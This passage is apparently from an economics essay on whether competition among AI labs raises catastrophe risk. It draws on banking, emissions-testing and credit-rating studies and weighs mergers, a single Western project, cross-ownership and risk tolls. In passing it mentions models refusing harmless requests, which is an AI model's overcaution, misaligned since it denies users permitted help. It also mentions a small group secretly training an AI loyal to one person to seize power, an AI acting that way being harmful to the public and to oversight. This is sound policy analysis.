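Unlike AI, banking has thousands of firms, detailed financial records, observable failures, and laws that changed competition at different times in different places.

American regulations once protected banks from competition by limiting where they could open branches and how much interest they could pay depositors. As these protections weakened, bank failures rose from fewer than 20 a year in the 1970s to around 200 a year in the late 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that competition had made banking licences less valuable, which gave banks less reason to be careful.

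Suppose a hypothetical bank can make safe loans that earn $4 million, or risky loans that earn $20 million half the time and otherwise bankrupt it. Government insurance repays the depositors if the bank fails, so they don't demand higher interest from a risky bank. If the bank has little competition and its future profits are worth $20 million, safe loans give its owners $24 million, while risky loans give them a 50% chance of $40 million, or $20 million on average. If competition cuts the value of future profits to $5 million, safe loans give the owners $9 million and risky loans an average of $12.5 million, so they prefer the risky loans.

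Keeley found that large American bank holding companies with more market power appeared to take less risk. He treated a high market value relative to the book value of a bank's assets as a sign of market power. Banks with higher ratios held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that investors considered them less likely to fail. The ratio is an imperfect measure, since good management could also make a bank both valuable and safe.

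Keeley's mechanism works because the gain from gambling stays the same while the bank's future becomes more valuable. In Gan's model, a larger lab also gains more from hurrying. The banking result therefore applies best to AI when a precaution costs a large lab about as much as a small one, such as a fixed set of tests that doesn't delay a release.

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argued that market power could make banks riskier by leading their borrowers to take more risk. Suppose a business borrows $100 for either a safe project that returns $126 or a risky one that returns $130 with an 80 percent chance and otherwise nothing. At 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves the business $21, and the risky one leaves it $20 on average. At 15 percent, the safe project leaves $11 and the risky one $12 on average. A bank that uses its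 market power to raise interest rates can therefore push its borrowers into riskier projects, and more of them default.

Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, combined this effect with the loss of interest income. Lower interest rates mean fewer defaults, but they also leave the bank with less income from good loans to cover losses on bad ones. In their model, adding banks to a very concentrated market can make failure less likely, while adding banks to an already competitive market makes failure more likely.

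The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss (2009), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, studied 8,235 banks in 23 developed countries. Banks with more market power had riskier loans, as Boyd and De Nicoló would expect, but less risk overall, as Keeley would expect. Extra capital seems to have offset part of the risk from the loans. Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, studied about 2,500 American banks and a separate sample from 134 non-industrialized countries. They found instead that banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail.

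Concentration and weak competition aren't the same thing. Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006), in *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises*, compared 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that banking crises were less likely where a few banks held most of the assets, but more likely where regulations restricted competition. Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2013), in *How Does Competition Affect Bank Risk-Taking?*, found no effect of standard concentration measures on bad loans in Spain, although banks with more power over loan prices had fewer bad loans. An industry of two AI labs would be highly concentrated, but the labs could still compete fiercely, and then neither would have the secure profits that make Keeley's banks careful.

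A large bank can also have less reason to be careful if it expects a government rescue. Brewer and Jagtiani (2013), in *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-To-Fail and to Become Systemically Important?*, studied eight American mergers that created banks with more than $100 billion in assets. They estimated that the buyers paid at least $15 billion extra for deals that took them past the size at which a rescue seemed likely.

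Expected bailouts seem to increase risk. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, studied German banks from 1995 to 2006, using regional politics to separate the chance of a bailout from the condition of the bank. A two-standard-deviation rise in the expected chance of a bailout raised the probability that a bank would get into serious trouble from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, found that protected banks took no more risk unless the state owned them, but their unprotected competitors took much more. One explanation is that protected banks can borrow cheaply, which reduces their competitors' profits and leaves those competitors with less to lose.

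Mergers between AI labs could create similar expectations. A government that relied on one or two labs for its defence might not let them go bankrupt after a disaster, so a merged lab could bear a smaller fraction of its losses than separate labs would. An unprotected rival might also take more risks to keep up. This concern applies to smaller disasters, since a government destroyed in a catastrophe could not rescue a lab.

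The banking studies mostly test whether firms with more to lose take fewer risks with their own survival. They provide little evidence on whether a large bank takes into account the losses its failure would cause other banks, and none on a race to be first.

### When customers want less care

Vehicle emissions testing isolates a different effect of competition. In New York, private garages test cars and are supposed to fail those that pollute too much. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, so most drivers would prefer a lenient garage. The state limited what garages could charge for a test, which left them fewer ways to attract customers.

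*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a considerably larger share of cars. They were also more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed, which helps explain their leniency. Similarly, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) found that California drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

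This evidence is closer to the missing AI study than the banking research, because the number of competitors varies across thousands of neighbourhoods. The comparison isn't perfect, since garages choose where to open and may cluster in areas where the cars are different. But it supports the view that competition can lead firms to neglect harm to the public.

The evidence on garages doesn't support the idea that a larger firm takes more account of the harm it causes because it bears more of that harm. A garage suffers almost none of the pollution from the cars it passes at inspection, however many competitors it has. If garages with fewer competitors are stricter, it is because their customers have fewer places to go. Those garages may still need the threat of a fine to be strict at all.

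AI labs face a similar temptation when a safeguard annoys customers, for example by making a model refuse harmless requests. But some customers want safer models. A hospital may pay more for a system that protects patients' records, whereas few drivers would pay more for a stricter emissions test. Competition for such customers could improve safety, at least against harms they would suffer themselves.

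Garages are small and numerous, so they can't show what happens when an industry has only a few large firms. Credit rating, which Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated until Fitch became a serious third competitor, is a better match. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. Agencies collect their fees from the companies they rate, so they have more reason to please those companies when they face more competition.

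Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute that competition was the cause. Fitch's share differed between industries, but so did other influences on ratings. Once they accounted for those influences, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Researchers could debate this because they knew every rating and which borrowers later defaulted. To study AI labs in the same way, they would need comparable records of the tests each lab ran, the risks it accepted and the accidents it narrowly avoided.

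## Merging labs or charging them for risk

Governments could try to reduce the danger by letting labs merge or by charging them for the risk they create. The two remedies address different costs. Suppose three labs are worth $500 billion each, and one of them could release a new model a month early. Doing so would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three labs and cost the public $15 trillion. The lab would earn an extra $2 billion that doesn't come from its rivals, plus $4 billion in expected profit that does.

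The lab gains $6 billion and bears $0.5 billion of the expected loss from catastrophe, so it hurries. It ignores $1 billion of expected catastrophe losses at the other two labs, the $4 billion of profit it takes from them, and $15 billion of expected losses to the public. The table shows how much of each cost the lab would count under different remedies.

| Remedy | Rivals' catastrophe losses ($1 billion) | Profit taken from rivals ($4 billion) | Public's losses ($15 billion) |
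|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the three labs merge | Half | Half | None |
| All three merge | All | All | None |
| Each lab gives rivals' profits a quarter of the weight of its own | A quarter | A quarter | None |
| A charge modelled on the airport toll | All | None | None |
| A charge for all the risk a lab imposes on others | All | None | All |

Even a merger of all three labs wouldn't stop this release, because the merged lab would gain $2 billion against an expected loss of $1.5 billion. The public's expected loss would be $15 billion.

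### The case for fewer labs

Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend a concentrated AI industry in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, for reasons that have little to do with safety. They argue that some market power may increase innovation, because firms need enough competition to push them, but not so much that rivals immediately copy their products and take their profits. They think the present frontier, with roughly four firms, may be close to the best balance. A leader earns high profits for a few months, until followers offer something similar for little or nothing, and then it has to invent something better.

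If innovation is fastest with four firms, those firms are in a fast race. Merging them into one would slow progress, but so would splitting them into forty. Goldstein and Salib sympathize with the argument for slowing AI to reduce existential risk, but they set it aside as a separate question from market power.

Their evidence also suggests that competitors would soon catch up with a merged lab that slowed down. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, while DeepSeek trained the stronger V3 for just over $5 million in late 2024, not counting the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs for a given capability halve every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years.

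### A promise to stop competing

Labs could also join forces without merging. In its 2018 charter, for example, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI and to help it instead. The terms would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Such a promise would end the contest between the two labs in its last and most dangerous stage. It could also bring AGI sooner, because the leader would gain the other lab's chips and staff. The safety benefit depends on whether the leader uses its new lead to slow down.

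OpenAI's charter promise to step aside for a safety-conscious rival also applies when it is most expensive to keep. Suppose arriving first is worth $1 trillion, and OpenAI has a 30 percent chance of doing so against the leader's 60 percent. Stepping aside would cost OpenAI $300 billion in expected profit. If that lowered the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, a lab worth $500 billion would avoid only $50 billion in expected losses. A large share in the winner could make up the difference, but the charter doesn't mention one. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the rival was safety-conscious enough.

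OpenAI's newer statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), doesn't repeat the promise. In it, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, since the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the promise in it. But rivals can do the joint work Altman describes without either one leaving the race.

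### One project for the West

A more ambitious proposal is to combine all Western AGI development into a single project that works closely with the US government. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is one of the most careful assessments of this idea. A single project would have no Western rivals. Thieves would have fewer security systems to attack, and the government could help defend them. Pooling the labs' computing power might also extend the American lead over China, leaving more time to pause before the most dangerous stage.

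Forethought doubts that these benefits would be large. Teams inside one project might still compete, and regulation could slow labs without merging them. Labs sometimes compete on safety, by examining one another's systems or publishing research that makes them look responsible. China might respond by merging its own labs or trying harder to steal the American models. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause development.

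The main objection is that a small group could more easily seize permanent power if it controlled a project without competitors. Such a project wouldn't need to sell its best models, so everyone else could fall far behind it. No rival lab would have the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct, such as secretly training an AI to be loyal to one person. The government could require the project to share its models with many companies and could limit its lobbying, but a project with enough power might ignore those rules.

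Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be "probably net bad", though it is very uncertain. This depends partly on its view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent. If the chance were 8 percent, a project that cut it by a quarter would lower it by 2 percentage points. The project would still do more harm than good if it raised the chance of permanent dictatorship by 3 points, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad. In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, replacing three racing labs with a monopoly that can delay for up to 12 months lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent. That 28-point reduction could outweigh a considerable risk of dictatorship.

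But in the same model, a common rule that allows the same delay also lowers the risk to 47 percent while leaving three labs in place. Anyone who prefers a single project for safety therefore needs to explain why the government could control one enormous lab but couldn't enforce that rule on three.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project run jointly by several governments, which could also end the race between the countries that joined. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that something so dangerous shouldn't be in the hands of oligarchs. A government that answers to voters has some reason to count the public's losses, so public ownership could internalize harms that a private merger can't. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thierer objects that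 every major technological revolution brings calls for central control. That pattern is a reason to be wary of such calls, but it doesn't show whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

### The price of concentration

Customers would probably pay more for AI from a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI's price for its best model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) over about eight months in 2025, while the model improved. A lab without rivals could have kept more of that saving.

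A monopoly may also hold back useful products. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) gives the example of AT&T, whose telephone monopoly paid for the research at Bell Labs. The company invented the answering machine, the speakerphone and the fibre-optic cable but didn't release them because it feared they would hurt its business. This kind of restraint has little to do with danger, so a monopoly lab might withhold a harmless product that threatened its revenue and release a risky one that didn't.

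Merging the labs would also make regulation harder. A government that relied on one lab for its defence systems and for most of what it knew about advanced AI couldn't credibly threaten to shut that lab down. With several labs, it can restrict one and buy from another, and ask one lab's researchers to check another's claims.

Corrigan also warns of a "digital monoculture", in which a few developers make nearly identical systems with the same weaknesses. Suppose each lab's model has a 5 percent chance per year of failing because of a hidden flaw. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that three labs all fail in the same year is 1 in 8,000, and customers can usually switch to a model that still works. With a single lab, the chance that everyone loses service is 1 in 20. But having more labs raises the risk of a catastrophe that any one of them could cause. If each lab has a 5 percent chance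 of causing it, the total risk is about 14 percent with three labs, compared with 5 percent with one.

### Owning part of a rival

Labs might take one another's losses into account without merging if they had the same owners. If a lab gives a weight of λ (lambda) to the profits of each of its *N* − 1 equal rivals, it counts

(1 + (*N* − 1)λ)/*N*

of the industry's loss. At λ = 0 this is the usual 1/*N*, and at λ = 1 the labs behave like one company. With three labs and λ = 0.25, each counts 1.5/3, or half of the loss, as if there were only two labs.

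Shared ownership also weakens the contest, because a lab that gets ahead takes profit from rivals it partly cares about. In Gan's model, where *V* is the hazard that a month's delay removes, the weight λ changes a racing lab's hurdle to

*V* ≥ [*Nr* + (1 − λ)κ(*N* − 1)π] / [1 + (*N* − 1)λ].

With Gan's main numbers and three labs, the results are:

| Weight on each rival's profit (λ) | Part of the industry's loss counted | Hurdle per month |
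|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 8.25% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 6.25% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 4.25% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.25% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.25% |

At λ = 0.25, the three labs would be slightly more careful than two separate ones, whose hurdle is 5 percent. They would also have less reason to undercut one another's prices, so shared ownership has some of the drawbacks of a merger.

AI companies already own parts of one another. When Anthropic went public in November, Amazon held 14.6 percent of it and Google held 13.4 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Google also owns about 5 percent of SpaceX, the parent of xAI (Mullick 2026, *Google now owns 5% of SpaceX after historic IPO*). If the five American frontier labs were equally valuable and Google weighed losses at Anthropic and xAI in proportion to its ownership, it would take into account about 24 percent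 of the industry's loss, or (1 + 0.134 + 0.05)/5, instead of 20 percent without those stakes.

These stakes give Google a reason to care about Anthropic's losses, but they give Anthropic no reason to care about Google's. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's seven co-founders control the company through a single special share. Nvidia and Microsoft bought Anthropic shares too, and Goldstein and Salib cite a report that Amazon and Nvidia invested in OpenAI in February. But investors who own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic can get the two companies to avoid harming each other only if they have influence over both.

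Some of these owners also profit from a faster race. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, mostly over the next decade, and cloud providers keep a fee when they sell its models. Lichtenberg reports that sales through cloud marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. An owner that earns money from each sale may lose more from a delayed model than it gains from a safer industry.

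*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reports that Altman has floated the idea that the leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to US sovereign funds. This would create a common owner, but a weak one. Suppose a different investor owns the other 95 percent of each lab, and managers weigh owners' interests in proportion to the shares they hold. Managers then give a weight of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 to a dollar of their own lab's profit and 0.05² = 0.0025 to a dollar of a rival's. The ratio of the second weight to the first, λ, is about 0.003, which would hardly change anything. The government might use its influence to protect the public rather than to raise profits, but it would also earn money when the labs grew.

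### A toll on risk

Goldstein and Salib oppose breaking up or price-regulating the labs, but they want governments to regulate the risks that labs impose on others. A charge could do this directly. An airport toll can exclude the delay that an airline already counts because it falls on its own flights. For AI, let *h* be the probability of catastrophe that a lab's action adds, *L* the total loss to all labs, and *s* the lab's share of that loss. A toll that credits the lab for what it already bears would be

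*h*(1 − *s*)*L*.

Suppose three labs hold 60, 30 and 10 percent of the industry's $1.5 trillion, and each considers a release that would add 0.1 percentage points of risk. The table gives the charge for each release in billions of dollars, first for the labs' losses alone and then with the public's $15 trillion included.

| Lab's share | Labs' losses, with credit | Labs' losses, no credit | Labs' and public's losses, with credit | Labs' and public's losses, no credit |
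|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 1.5 | 15.60 | 16.5 |
| 30% | 1.05 | 1.5 | 16.05 | 16.5 |
| 10% | 1.35 | 1.5 | 16.35 | 16.5 |

If the charge covers only the labs' losses, the largest lab pays less than half as much as the smallest for the same added risk. A merger between the two largest would reduce their charge to $0.15 billion. This discount is justified only if a large lab limits risk to protect itself, and the airport evidence that it does is weak.

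Smaller competitors weaken the case for a discount further. If they add back a fraction ρ of the risk that a leader removes, the leader's restraint protects it less, and the right toll becomes

*h*[1 − (1 − ρ)*s*]*L*.

For the largest lab, an offset rate of 0.6 raises the charge from $0.60 billion to $1.14 billion. At an offset rate of 1, the credit disappears and every developer owes the same $1.5 billion. Charging the small developers could make them less eager to fill the gap, which would restore some of the case for a credit. A regulator would therefore need to know how followers respond before setting the credit.

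The discount matters much less once the charge covers the public's losses. No lab bears those losses, so every lab owes the full $15 billion for them, whatever its size. Charging each of the three labs $16.5 billion would overcharge the largest by only 6 percent and give labs no reason to merge for a lower rate. But the model of Choi and colleagues implies that a full charge can be too high if a product is worth much more to customers than the lab earns from it.

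A risk charge also leaves labs with an incentive to race for each other's profits. Suppose the early release added only 0.02 percentage points of risk. Society would be better off waiting, because the total expected loss would be $3.3 billion and the release would create only $2 billion. But the lab would gain $6 billion before the charge, including $4 billion taken from its rivals, so it would still release early after paying for the entire expected loss. The regulator could add the $4 billion to the charge, but labs also take profit from rivals by making better products, which few people would want to tax. A common rule for all labs avoids this problem.

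If the public's losses are large enough, though, a risk charge can outweigh the incentive to race. In Gan's three-lab race, a month's lead is worth 2.75 percent of a lab's value. One lab's delay removes a third of *V*, and if the public would lose ten times as much as the three labs combined, a catastrophe would cost 33 times what one lab is worth. Under a full charge, a month's delay therefore saves the lab 11*V*, so it waits whenever *V* is at least 2.75/11, or 0.25 percent. This is the same threshold as under the labs' best common rule, so the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent even though the labs would still be competing. The public would want them to go slower still, because the common rule ignores the public's losses.

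### Measuring the risk and collecting the money

An airport can count flights and minutes of delay, but nobody can observe a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If one expert estimates that a release adds 0.05 percentage points and another estimates 0.5, the full charge is $8.25 billion by the first estimate and $82.5 billion by the second.

A regulator could charge for something easier to measure than risk, such as computing power. But labs that find better methods can build a more dangerous model with the same chips, and the charge would give them another reason to look. If the regulator instead based the charge on safety test results, a lab that found a danger would pay more than one that hadn't looked. The regulator could reverse this incentive by assuming a high risk until a lab showed that its risk was lower. Labs would then want to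 test, but they would also want to choose the most favourable tests, so outside evaluators would have to run the testing.

The sums could also be more than labs can pay. In the scenario where a full charge lowers the risk to 6 percent, the labs would still owe about $0.9 trillion for the public's expected losses, or 60 percent of their combined value. At a risk of 75 percent, they would owe more than $11 trillion. A bill that large would bankrupt them, and bankruptcy weakens the charge just as it weakens liability.

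Collecting the charge before each release would at least keep a lab from taking a risk and then failing to pay. The regulator could also give each lab a fixed allowance, to leave it enough money to operate. With an allowance of 0.3 percentage points of added risk a year, a lab that added 0.4 points would pay $16.5 billion for the extra 0.1, and one that added 0.2 would receive the same amount. Each lab would have the same incentive to avoid another tenth of a point as under the full charge, but would pay only for risk above its allowance. The allowance must not depend on a lab's past risk, or labs would take more risk now to get a larger allowance later.

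Small and foreign developers are harder to charge. A company worth $50 million can't pay $1 billion for the expected harm from an open-weight model, and a foreign company may owe the American regulator nothing. The regulator could bar such a company from releasing or selling its model in the United States, but people could still download a model published abroad. If American labs paid the full charge while foreign ones paid nothing, some of the risk would move to developers that the regulator can't reach.
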